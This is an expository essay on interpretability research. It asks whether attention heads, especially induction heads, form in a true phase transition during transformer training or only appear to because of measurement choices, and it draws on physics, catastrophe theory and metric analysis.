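# Do Attention Heads Emerge in a Phase Transition, or Does Measurement Make It Look That Way?

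## Induction heads and the claim that they form suddenly

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives a probability for every possible next token. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the start of training, the heads have random weights and do nothing useful. By the end, many have distinct jobs, such as attending to the previous token, to the place where a phrase occurred earlier, or to grammatical relations. Several research groups have tracked heads through training and reported that these jobs appear suddenly, in a "phase change" or "phase transition". Critics of similar reports about language models' abilities have replied that the choice of measurement can produce a sudden jump. The question is whether that also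 explains the reports about attention heads.

Whether induction heads form suddenly matters because developers would like to know in advance what a model will be able to do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that where a capability can arrive after a little extra training, tests of a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one. Developers who monitor the mechanism behind a capability get a warning if it builds up slowly before the behaviour changes, but may get none if it forms all at once. Encouragingly, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two settings chosen before training predict when induction heads will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) presents forecasts of the same event for individual training runs, based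 on an earlier change inside the network. Neither result shows that the event is gradual, because a sudden event can also be predictable.

### Heads, loss and checkpoints

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its training loss. The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and the training loss is the average over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on it, and a model that gives it a probability of one has a loss of zero. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers have to compare checkpoints to find out when a head developed its function, and they can't see what happened between two of them.

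Inside the model, every position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer adds something to it. A head computes three things from these vectors: a query q for the current position, and a key k and a value v for each position it can attend to. The match between query and key decides where the head attends, and the values decide what it brings back:

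attention from position i to position j: α(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ)

output at position i: the sum over j of α(i, j) · vⱼ, which a final matrix maps back into the vector at i

The softmax makes the attention weights positive and makes them add up to one, so a head that attends more to one token must attend less to others. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that a head has two separable parts, one set of weights that controls which tokens it reads from and another that controls what it copies from them.

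### A circuit of two heads

Elhage and colleagues analyzed attention-only transformers with one or two layers and found what they named induction heads in the two-layer models. When a token A reappears after an earlier A B, an induction head attends to that B and makes B more likely as the next token. This requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends to the token just before the current one.

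The Anthropic researchers use the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* as their running example, and the name "Dursley" in it shows how the two heads work together. The model receives "The Dursleys" as the four tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the name has occurred once and the text has now reached the second "urs".

1. At the first occurrence, the previous-token head attends from "leys" to "urs" and adds a copy of what it finds there to the vector at "leys". That vector now encodes two facts: the token here is "leys", and the token before it was "urs".
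2. At the second "urs", the induction head computes its query from the current token, so the query encodes "urs".
3. The induction head computes its keys from the part of each vector that the previous-token head wrote. The key at "leys" therefore encodes "urs" as well. Query and key match, and most of the attention goes to "leys".
4. The head copies what it attends to. Its output raises the model's score for "leys", which becomes the likelier next token.

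The procedure depends on the third step, where every key describes the token one place back. It works the same way whatever tokens A and B are, so it also works on strings of random tokens that never appeared in the training text.

This is also why one layer is not enough. With no earlier head to write to it, the vector at "leys" encodes only "leys", so an attention score computed from it cannot depend on what came before. (Aoyama and colleagues mention a theoretical exception for models whose width grows exponentially.) One-layer models do copy, but crudely, because their heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next given the general statistics of the language, whether or not those tokens followed the current one earlier in the text. Researchers can therefore use one-layer models as a control, since a change during training that is due to induction heads should not appear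 in them.

The textbook account describes the previous-token head more completely than the induction head. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested it on other two-layer models in a comment that accompanies Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Scherlis replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealized one and measured how much of the loss increase from deleting the head this avoided. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to exact matches (and otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and including matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%.

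### Two scores

To follow these heads through training, researchers need numbers they can compute at every checkpoint. The prefix-matching score measures a single head. The experimenter draws a sequence of n random tokens, repeats it, and records how much attention the head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed the same token in the first. In the form that Aoyama and colleagues write down, for a head h:

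prefix-matching score(h) = (1/n) · Σ αₕ(i, i − (n − 1)), summed over i = n + 1, …, 2n

With n = 50, position 51 repeats position 1, so the formula counts the attention from position 51 to position 2, then from 52 to 3, and so on. A perfect induction head scores 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over the text so far would score less than 0.02. Olsson and colleagues averaged over ten sequences, each made of four copies of a random 25-token string. The tokens are random so that a head can't score well by attending to words that merely tend to follow each other in English.

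Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by both its attention pattern and its copying, meaning that it raises the probability of the token it attends to. They score copying separately, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The in-context learning score measures the whole model. "In-context learning" here means that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, because it has more context to draw on. The score is a difference between two losses, each an average over many texts:

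in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The in-context learning score is negative when context helps, and people usually quote its absolute value. "0.4 nats of in-context learning" means that the loss is 0.4 nats lower at token 500 than at token 50. The model therefore gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Olsson and colleagues admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but they found the same pattern with others they tried.

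### What Olsson and colleagues observed

The claim that induction heads form suddenly comes from "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic. It analysed checkpoints from 34 transformers, each trained once. The models ranged from a single attention-only layer to 40 layers with 13 billion parameters.

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning developed early and quickly. It measured less than 0.15 nats before about 2.5 billion tokens of training and roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion, then stayed at that level for the rest of training. (For the small models, the same authors elsewhere put the change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.) The final figure hardly depended on model size, which is surprising because larger models are better at nearly everything. The authors attribute this to large models gaining most of their advantage within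 the first ten tokens of a text, then improving by about the same amount as small ones.

In the same stretch of training, some heads also went from low to high scores on prefix matching. The training loss, which otherwise fell ever more slowly, briefly fell faster, leaving a small bump that was the only place where the curve was not convex. Even a small bump is notable because the loss averages over many tokens, and most individual abilities are too small to leave a trace in it.

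The last sign concerns the losses on individual tokens. The researchers recorded each model's loss on the same 10,000 tokens at every checkpoint, treated each set of losses as a point in space, and plotted the point's path along the two directions in which it varied most. For models with two or more layers, the path turned sharply during the window. One-layer models showed no such turn and no bump in their loss curves, formed no induction heads, and acquired little in-context learning.

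The *Harry Potter* passage also shows which predictions changed during the window. The loss on "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys" fell steeply, while the loss on "Potter", at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", rose. Both earlier instances of "Mrs" in the passage come before "Dursley", and the models had begun to predict the same continuation a third time. An induction head would make them worse at "Mrs Potter" in this way, but a general improvement in their grasp of English would not. The paper offers this one paragraph of text as an illustration, but it ties the change in behaviour to the mechanism more closely than any of the aggregate curves do.

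Olsson and colleagues called the whole event a "phase change", "perhaps analogous to e.g. ice melting". In places they also called it discontinuous.

### How much the observations can carry

The authors used the derivative of the in-context learning score to place the shaded band that marks the phase change in the paper's plots, so the band lies where that score was changing fastest. In-context learning therefore rises steeply inside the band by construction. The paper also found that induction heads form, the loss bends and the token losses change direction inside the same band, which the choice of band did not guarantee.

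The agreement across 34 models is also weaker evidence than 34 independent results would be. Apart from a set of small models trained only on books, which behaved the same way, all the models saw essentially the same kind of data, and those that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Each model was trained only once, so the results don't show how much the timing would vary by chance. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that no scheduled change in the training settings seems to account for the event. Yet in the small models the learning rate was still rising to its full value over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window of 1 to 3 billion. The rising learning rate is unlikely to be the cause, because one-layer models trained in the same way show no bump, but it could still affect how steep the curves look.

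The date at which an induction head "forms" depends on the threshold chosen on a continuous scale. The authors note in a footnote that their measurements give a continuum, although a clear subset of heads scores well above chance. Scores vary even among three heads from the 13-billion-parameter model that they count as induction heads. One that copies text literally scores 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. One that helps with translation scores 0.85 and 0.20, and one that matches abstract patterns scores 0.94 and 0.69.

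"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is careful about causation. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together, but a third factor could enable both. Perhaps the model is learning at that point to use the output of one layer in the next, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. The large models had only about 15 checkpoints each, and the paper notes that coincidence in time is weaker evidence when there are so few checkpoints. Its experiments altering the architecture and deleting heads provide stronger evidence.

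The claim has lasted well as a landmark. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, describes it as a standard reference point for work on emergence during training, and found induction heads within roughly the first 2% of training in three models of about a billion active parameters. The token counts have proved less stable. Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the event anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens, and their own experiments show why it moves. Induction heads appear after about

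e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62) weight updates,

where B is the batch size (the number of text sequences the model processes per update) and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, and the size of the model made no significant difference.

### Three questions

"Induction heads form in a phase transition" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

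The first is that the network really changes, and the jump in the curve is not an artifact of how it was measured. For induction heads, the evidence for this is already good. Prefix matching on random tokens and loss on ordinary text are quite different measurements, yet they change together, and both stay flat in models that cannot form the circuit.

The second claim is that the change is abrupt, meaning that it takes a short time compared with the training before it. This is much less clear than the plots suggest. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is as long as all the training before it. For the small models, the window from 1 to 3 billion tokens is twice as long as the training before it and takes up a fifth of the entire run. For the large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" puts the window at perhaps 1–2% of the way through training, so it is brief compared with the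 whole run. These are rough ranges that cover many models, and the steep part in any one model may be shorter. Even so, "sudden" has no meaning here without a stated time axis and something to compare the window with.

The third claim is that the change is a phase transition in the physicists' strict sense, which involves a mathematical singularity in the limit of an infinitely large system. Curves from single training runs cannot establish that, and most authors do not intend it. Barez and colleagues use the term broadly for qualitative shifts and say that they do not assume discontinuity. Aoyama and colleagues use "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" interchangeably. A few authors do mean it strictly. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, derive a phase transition for a single-layer attention network that learns to copy, as a simplified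 model of the first half of the induction circuit. Their transition is driven by the amount of training data rather than the time elapsed in a run, so applying their result to the 2022 curves requires a further argument.

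## What counts as a phase transition

In physics, a phase transition is a change in a system's large-scale behaviour that becomes singular, or non-analytic, when the system is infinitely large. This means that the graph of some quantity has a jump, a corner or an infinitely steep point, so no single smooth formula describes both sides of it. The definition does not require suddenness, and many fast changes are not phase transitions. Melting ice and boiling water change abruptly, but in some other transitions the quantity grows from zero without a jump.

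### Order parameters and singularities

The standard example is a magnet. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains it with the Ising model, a grid of "spins" that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to align, heat disrupts this alignment, and an outside magnetic field favours one direction. The temperature and the field are the control parameters, the quantities an experimenter varies. The order parameter is the magnetization, the average of all the spins. It is zero when the spins point in random directions and nonzero when they line up.

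An infinite two-dimensional grid has two kinds of transition. One, called first-order, happens when the magnet is cold and the field rises slowly from just below zero to just above it. The magnetization jumps from a definite negative value to a definite positive one without taking any value in between.

Now switch the field off and cool the magnet from a high temperature. Above a critical temperature Tc the magnetization is exactly zero, and below it the magnetization grows continuously from zero. This is a second-order, or continuous, transition. In mean-field theory, a simplified treatment in which every spin responds to the average of all the others, the magnetization m obeys

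m = tanh(m · Tc/T), which gives m ≈ √(3(1 − T/Tc)) just below Tc.

At 1% below the critical temperature Tc, m is about 0.17, and at 0.01% below, it is about 0.017. m falls to zero without a jump, but this is still a transition because the curve has a singularity at Tc, where it goes from infinitely steep just below to flat above.

For attention heads, the order parameter could be the alignment between a head's weights and some feature of the data, and the control parameter the amount of training data per dimension. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) use these quantities in the strict sense and derive a second-order transition, so the heads in their model start to specialize without a jump.

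Kadanoff gives a short argument for why a phase transition requires infinite size. Every large-scale property of the magnet comes from a sum with one exponential term for each possible arrangement of the spins. With finitely many spins, the sum has finitely many terms, all smooth and positive, so the sum and its logarithm are smooth too. The magnetization follows from that logarithm, so only an infinite sum can produce a jump or a corner. Physicists were slow to agree on this, and at a meeting in 1937 the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

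Strictly speaking, then, no real magnet or neural network has a phase transition. Kadanoff accepts this conclusion and treats transitions as extrapolations from the behaviour of large bodies. *Theories of Matter* (2010) states the general rule as an "extended singularity theorem": a sharp transition requires some kind of infinity in the system, usually, but not necessarily, an infinite number of particles.

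### Rounded transitions and crossovers

In a finite system, a phase transition is rounded, so a jump becomes a steep slope and a corner becomes a smooth bend. A crossover is also a fast change, but it stays smooth however large the system becomes. The two can look the same at any one size. Physicists tell them apart by finite-size scaling: they measure the same curve at several sizes and check whether it keeps getting sharper as the system grows.

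Two small magnets show how this works and how it can mislead. In the first, N spins are bound so tightly that they always point the same way, roughly as in a cold two-dimensional magnet. The field h acts on all of them together, so the average magnetization is tanh(Nh), and its slope at zero field is N. When plotted against Nh instead of h, the curves for all sizes coincide. Physicists look for this "data collapse" as evidence of a real transition.

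In the second magnet, N spins form a ring and each interacts only with its two neighbours. Ernst Ising found no transition in one dimension, even for an infinite chain. The slope at zero field is e^(2K) · (1 − a^N)/(1 + a^N), where K = 2 is the coupling strength and a = tanh K.

| Number of spins | Slope, spins bound together | Slope, spins in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 19 |
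| 100 | 100 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 55 |

Anyone who tested only 10 and 20 spins would conclude that both magnets were approaching a jump. The ring stops getting sharper because the influence of one spin on another fades over about 27 spins, so further spins add almost no sharpness. A finite-size test therefore needs a wide range of sizes.

To test for a phase transition in attention heads, a researcher would train models of increasing width, scale the amount of data to match, and measure how sharply specialization sets in as the data increase. In a first-order transition, the whole rise narrows towards a jump as the models get wider. In a second-order transition, specialization still grows gradually beyond the threshold at every size, and only the rounded bend at the threshold sharpens towards a corner. Catteau and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on finite networks cannot by themselves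 establish a singularity, and they suggest repeating their language-model experiment across model sizes. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size does not affect when induction heads appear, but that finding cannot replace this test, which measures how sharp the change is.

However, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) expect qualitative changes during training to be more gradual in larger models. If they are right, the changes would fail a finite-size test, at least when measured on the whole model. A large model could still contain many separate, overlapping transitions.

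### Smooth growth that looks like a jump

Most reports about attention heads plot a score against training time, but time is not a control parameter. A physicist can set a magnet's temperature, wait for the magnet to settle, and then measure it. A network in the middle of training has not settled, so a steep curve may only show how fast it is moving towards a state that was available from the start.

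Logistic growth is the simplest example. Let m be the strength of a head's function, from 0 to 1, and let it grow according to

dm/dt = r · m · (1 − m).

Growth is slow when m is small because there is little to build on, and slow again near 1 because there is little left to gain. The induction circuit may develop in a similar way. The previous-token head and the induction head are each useful only to the extent that the other works, so training strengthens them slowly while both are weak.

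If m starts at m₀, the solution is

m(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − T))), with T = (1/r) · ln((1 − m₀)/m₀).

The delay T is the time m takes to reach half its final height, and it grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/m₀, where m₀ is the starting value. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final height takes ln(81)/r, or about 4.39/r, regardless of m₀.

| Start, m₀ | Delay to half height | Rise from 10% to 90% | Rise divided by delay |
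|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.60/r | 4.39/r | 0.96 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.21/r | 4.39/r | 0.48 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.42/r | 4.39/r | 0.24 |

All three curves are smooth, and nothing special happens when the rise becomes visible. From the first step, m grows by the same factor in every unit of time while it is small. On a plot with linear axes, however, the third curve looks flat for a long time and then rises sharply.

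If time is rescaled so that every curve has the same delay, the rise gets steeper as m₀ shrinks and becomes a true step in the limit as m₀ goes to zero. This step is a singularity, and it comes from an infinity, as the theorem requires, but it exists only on the rescaled axis. In ordinary training time, the rise takes 4.39/r at every starting value.

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, conjecture a transition of this kind. In their simplified model, the difference between heads starts at about η/√D, where D is the number of dimensions and η sets the scale of the initial weights, and then grows exponentially. They argue that the time at which heads specialize, divided by ln(√D/η), approaches a fixed value as D grows. They call this a dynamical phase transition and support it with an informal derivation and simulations.

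Such a transition is hard to confirm because the logarithm grows slowly. With η = 1, widening a model from 768 to 12,288 dimensions raises ln(√D/η) only from 3.3 to 4.7. Even if the conjecture held for full transformers, the larger model's curve would look only modestly sharper relative to its delay.

Logistic growth can also match the abruptness in the 2022 induction-head study. Olsson and colleagues report a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is about 0.67 times as long as the training before its midpoint. A logistic curve that started at 0.1% of its final height would have about the same ratio. A curve as steep as the reported one can therefore arise without any threshold, though this doesn't show that the growth was logistic.

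### Looser meanings and how researchers date the event

In machine learning, "phase transition" usually means a fast change. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) uses it interchangeably with "breakthrough", "break" and "emergence" for a sudden change in behaviour during a brief window of training. Aoyama and colleagues apply it to "any abrupt change in a target behavior or metric of interest". *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) uses it for the rapid appearance of specialized attention patterns early in training. These definitions are reasonable, but none of them includes a control parameter or a limit of infinite size.

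What the looser definitions do need is a rule for saying when the event happened. Chen and colleagues, who study heads that attend to grammatically related words, use this one:

break(f, Δ) = the time t that maximizes [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the metric and Δ is a chosen number of training steps. The first bracket is the change just after t, and the second is the change just before it. If a score is 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40 at three successive points, the expression equals 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26 at the middle one. The rule picks the time when this value is largest, which is approximately the point of greatest acceleration. For a rising score, that is the start of the rise. For a falling loss, it is where the fall levels off, so finding the start of the drop requires reversing the sign.

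The rule gives comparable dates for different metrics in the same run, so researchers can ask which changed first. It cannot show that a change was abrupt, because almost any curve has a point where it bends most. For logistic growth with a small Δ, the rule always places the break where m reaches 21%, whether the rise takes an hour or a month. The break also depends on Δ, and with Δ = 10/r it moves back to where m is only about 0.5%. The size of the bend would give some information about sharpness, but the formula returns only its time.

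Aoyama and colleagues instead fit connected straight segments to the prefix-matching curve and define the point of emergence as the first knot, where the first two segments meet. They also record the slope of the segment after the knot, which lets them distinguish "shifting", when a training setting changes when emergence begins, from "slanting", when it changes the steepness. Batch size, for instance, shifted the curve without slanting it, so an earlier change is not necessarily faster.

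Fitting straight segments to a smooth curve produces corners that aren't in the data. On a logistic curve, a straight line along the steepest part meets the floor 2/r before half height, when m is already at 12%. This bias matters little for predicting how the date changes between training configurations, because the same bias affects every run. But the corner comes from the fitting method, so it isn't evidence of a discontinuity. The procedure also doesn't show whether induction heads formed at all, which Aoyama and colleagues determine separately before comparing dates.

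Olsson and colleagues report a bump in the loss curve, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a distinct event because many curves have no bump. Still, a smooth curve can have a bump. All three methods work on individual training runs, so they cannot detect a singularity that exists only in a limit.

### Tests from catastrophe theory

Developmental psychologists had a similar problem decades ago. Jean Piaget had claimed that children's thinking develops in stages, and researchers disagreed about how to tell a real stage transition from a quick improvement. In *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, van der Maas and Molenaar (1992) proposed borrowing tests from catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies how smooth changes in control variables can produce jumps in behaviour. The theory applies to systems that settle at the minimum of some function, so it naturally suits networks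 that train by reducing a loss.

Their main model is the cusp. A behaviour Z settles where the function V = ¼Z⁴ − ½YZ² − XZ has a minimum, and so where

Z³ − YZ − X = 0.

X and Y are the control variables. When Y is held at 3 and X rises slowly from −3, Z stays negative and rises to −1 as X reaches 2. The minimum at negative Z then disappears, and Z jumps to 2. If X now falls, Z stays positive until X reaches −2, where it drops from 1 to −2. For X between −2 and 2, the system has two stable states, and which one it is in depends on its history. If instead X stays at zero and Y rises from a negative value, Z remains at zero until Y passes zero, then follows √Y or −√Y. This is the same continuous transition as in the mean-field magnet.

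The cusp predicts several signs of a transition, which catastrophe theorists call flags:

- Bimodality: near the jump, repeated measurements fall into two clusters, with an inaccessible region between them.
- Hysteresis: the upward and downward jumps happen at different values of the control variable.
- Rising variance: the behaviour fluctuates more as the transition approaches.
- Slow recovery: after a small disturbance, the system takes longer to return to its previous state.

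Van der Maas and Molenaar add two conditions. First, the control variable has to change continuously, because an abrupt cause can produce an abrupt effect without any reorganization inside the system. For a network, a sudden cut in the learning rate or a switch to new data would be such a cause. Second, time is not a control variable. They note that even a true jump takes time to complete, as when water boils, so the many training steps that induction heads take to form don't rule out a discontinuity.

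Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, applied tests of this kind to a neural network. They repeated earlier simulations in which a small network learned to predict which way a balance scale would tip, a task on which children seem to move from one rule to another. The tests found no evidence of stage transitions, although Hoogland and colleagues cite the paper as an early source for the idea that neural networks develop in stages.

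Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, later built a network for the same task that did reproduce the flags seen in children's data. As the title indicates, they regard the transition in their model as continuous. If they are right, flags can appear without an underlying discontinuity, so a positive result should be checked against smooth alternatives.

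All four tests could be run on attention heads, with some care. Bimodality is the simplest to test. A researcher would train many models with different random seeds at each of several dataset sizes until their scores settled, then plot the final score of the strongest induction head in each model. Two clusters at the same dataset size would suggest two stable states. Scores collected during training would be misleading, because a smooth curve can also produce two clusters if it passes quickly through the intermediate values. With logistic growth from 10⁻⁸, a random checkpoint from a run twice as long as the delay has only a 12% chance of scoring between 10% and 90% of the maximum. Pooling all the heads of one model would also be misleading, since most never become induction heads.

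Testing for hysteresis requires a control variable that can go down as well as up. The training data provide one, as Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form only if pairs of tokens recur often and reliably enough. They trained a fresh model for each setting, so their results can't show whether the outcome depends on a model's history. A test would train a single model, slowly making the repetitions more reliable until the heads form, then slowly reversing the change until they disappear. If the heads disappeared at a much lower reliability than the one at which they formed, the gap could be due to hysteresis or merely to slow forgetting. Repeating the experiment at half the speed would help distinguish the two, because a gap due to slow forgetting should shrink.

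Catteau and colleagues found a hint of rising variance: random seeds differed more near the dataset size at which grammatical heads emerge. They suggest using such fluctuations to locate candidate transitions. But seeds also differ most on the steepest part of any smooth curve, where a small shift to the left or right makes a large difference in height. It is therefore useful to compare the observed spread with the spread that such shifts alone would produce.

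To test for slow recovery, a researcher would disturb the weights of one head in a settled model, continue training, and measure how long the score takes to return to its previous value. In the cusp model with X = 0 and Y below zero, recovery time is proportional to 1/|Y|, so recovery takes 100 times longer at Y = −0.01 than at Y = −1. An undisturbed copy trained on the same data in the same order would show which changes were due to the disturbance. Slow recovery and rising variance are the more relevant flags for the second-order transition that Catteau and colleagues derive. A continuous transition has no hysteresis, so failing to find hysteresis would not count against it.

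## How the choice of metric affects apparent suddenness

The best-known argument that measurement can make changes look sudden concerns what language models can do, not what happens inside them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In response, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these abilities look sudden only because of the metrics researchers chose.

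### The mirage argument

The argument has four premises:

1. As models get larger, their loss per token falls smoothly, roughly as a power law. The probability of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
2. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L.
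3. A test with few questions cannot distinguish a very low score from zero.
4. Developers train few very large models, so the plotted points skip most of the rise.

Together, these can turn a smooth improvement into a flat line followed by a jump.

For ten-token answers, when per-token accuracy p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the exact-match score rises from 0.11 to 0.60, while the average number of wrong tokens falls only from 2 to 0.5. At p = 0.5, the model can appear to have no ability even though it gets half its tokens right, because its exact-match score is about 0.001 and a test of 100 questions has a 91% chance of recording no correct answers.

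Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but their predictions held up on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When scored by accuracy, the ability to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer, they found smooth improvement. With larger test sets, even the small models scored above chance on accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities: exact match and multiple choice grade, which gives full credit if the right option is the most probable and none otherwise.

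"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" deliberately produced a jump through its choice of metric. In small networks that compress and reconstruct images, the error fell smoothly with network size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* shows that a metric can create apparent emergence, but not that it did so in every reported case. The preprint calls metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", and the published version weakens this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities".

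### Which premises apply to attention heads

Schaeffer and colleagues compared the task scores of fully trained models of different sizes. Studies of attention heads instead follow a single model through training and measure its internal parts, so each premise of their argument needs to be checked again for heads.

The premise that loss falls smoothly is the weakest one here. Scaling laws describe the final losses of different models and don't imply that the loss falls smoothly within one run. In models that form induction heads, the loss curve has a bump just when the heads form. The premise that scoring magnifies small changes in the loss applies to some head metrics but not others. It doesn't apply to the in-context learning score, for example, which is a difference between two average losses. Low resolution is hardly a problem, because experimenters can generate as many random test sequences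 as they like, and an attention weight can show a rise from 1% to 2% where an exact-match test would show nothing. The concern about sparse sampling applies fully, with checkpoints in place of model sizes.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn about multiple comparisons. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, so some combinations would probably look emergent by chance. Similarly, a researcher who tracks six attention patterns in each of a model's 144 heads has 864 curves to choose from, so one head with a sudden curve is weak evidence of a phase transition. This objection mostly doesn't apply to induction heads, because they formed in the same training window in every multi-layer model of the 2022 study.

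### Attention weights

The prefix-matching score is an average of attention weights, which are continuous, so no cutoff can produce a jump in it. But a continuous metric can still bend a curve. Suppose a head can attend to 100 positions, and its query–key score for the right position rises steadily from zero while the other 99 scores stay at zero. When the score is s, the attention on the right position is

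e^s / (e^s + 99).

| Score for the right position | Attention on it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2.4 | 10% |
| 4.6 | 50% |
| 6.8 | 90% |

The first 2.4 units of score raise attention from 1% to 10%, and the next 4.4 raise it from 10% to 90%. This is the logistic curve again, but here its S shape comes from the softmax alone, because nothing compounds and the score rises no faster in the middle.

That curve would hardly look sudden, since the rise from 10% to 90% takes about as long as the delay before half height. However, the score is a product of a query and a key, and the model learns both. If both grow steadily, the score grows with the square of time, and the rise takes 0.49 times as long as the delay. In an induction head, the key also depends on the previous-token head's output. If all three factors grow steadily, the ratio of rise to delay falls to 0.33. The window Olsson and colleagues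 reported has a ratio of about 0.67, so steady changes in the weights could produce a rise at least that steep.

Still, the bend occurs in the network itself, not just in the measurement, because the softmax is part of the network and later layers receive what the head copies in proportion to its attention. The same head's match between query and key improves gradually, while the information it passes on increases in an S-curve. Plotting the log-odds of attention, ln(α/(1 − α)), shows the gradual part. In the example, this equals s − ln 99, a straight line in s.

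### Thresholds and head counts

Some studies count the heads that pass a threshold. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) measures a head's selectivity, which is its attention to a target position divided by a baseline for the other positions. Heads count as part of the induction circuit if their selectivity is at least 50, and as previous-token heads if it is at least 100. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu's formation curve is the number of heads that pass such a screen at each checkpoint.

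Counting the heads whose selectivity exceeds a threshold can make gradual development look sudden. Each head enters the count between two checkpoints, however slowly its selectivity grew. The count can still show whether heads cross the threshold at different times, but not how quickly any one of them developed.

The baseline also affects how sudden the change looks. The formula in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses uniform attention as the baseline, which would limit selectivity to 255 in its 256-token test sequences. Yet the paper reports previous-token heads with selectivities above a million, so the calculation probably divided by the attention that the other positions actually received. That attention shrinks towards zero as a head specializes, which makes the ratio grow very large. In the softmax example, this version of selectivity equals e^s, so it looks sudden on a linear axis even though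 the score rises steadily. It also makes the date of formation depend heavily on the threshold, because a head would take twice as long to reach a selectivity of 100 as to reach 10.

The number of induction heads counted also depends on the threshold. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, Xu found 11 induction heads at a threshold of 10, 6 at 30 and 3 at 50. To choose between thresholds, Xu deleted the heads that scored above each one and measured how much worse the model became at copying. Deleting the three heads above 50 had 94% of the full effect.

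This is a better reason for a threshold than convention, since it connects the count to what the heads do. But the test was hard for these models even when they were intact. OLMo 1B, another open model, completed only 1% of the patterns correctly (about 20 out of 2,000), so its result depends on very few answers. The test also used fully trained models, so it doesn't show that crossing 50 is a meaningful moment during training.

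### Accuracy, rank and logit attribution

Other metrics are computed from the model's output. Copying accuracy is the share of positions in a repeated random sequence at which the model's most probable next token is correct. Mean rank is the correct token's average place in a list of all tokens sorted by probability.

A calculation shows how differently metrics can respond to the same change. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, as in GPT-2, and the wrong tokens' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The right token's score starts at the average of the wrong tokens' scores and rises steadily.

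| Score of the right token | Mean rank | Accuracy | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,129 | 0% | 11.3 |
| 1 | 7,974 | 0% | 10.3 |
| 2 | 1,144 | 0% | 9.3 |
| 3 | 69 | 0% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 20% | 7.3 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 99% | 6.3 |

By the time the score reaches 2, the mean rank has completed 95% of its fall, but accuracy is still zero. Accuracy rises almost entirely between scores of 3.5 and 5, while the loss falls in a straight line. The same steady change therefore looks like an early drop in mean rank, a late jump in accuracy, and no sudden change in loss.

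Logit attribution measures how much a single head's output directly raises the score of the right token compared with the other tokens in the sequence. This is roughly the head's attention multiplied by the strength of its copying, so its curve also shows the bend that the softmax produces in attention. It excludes anything the head contributes through later layers.

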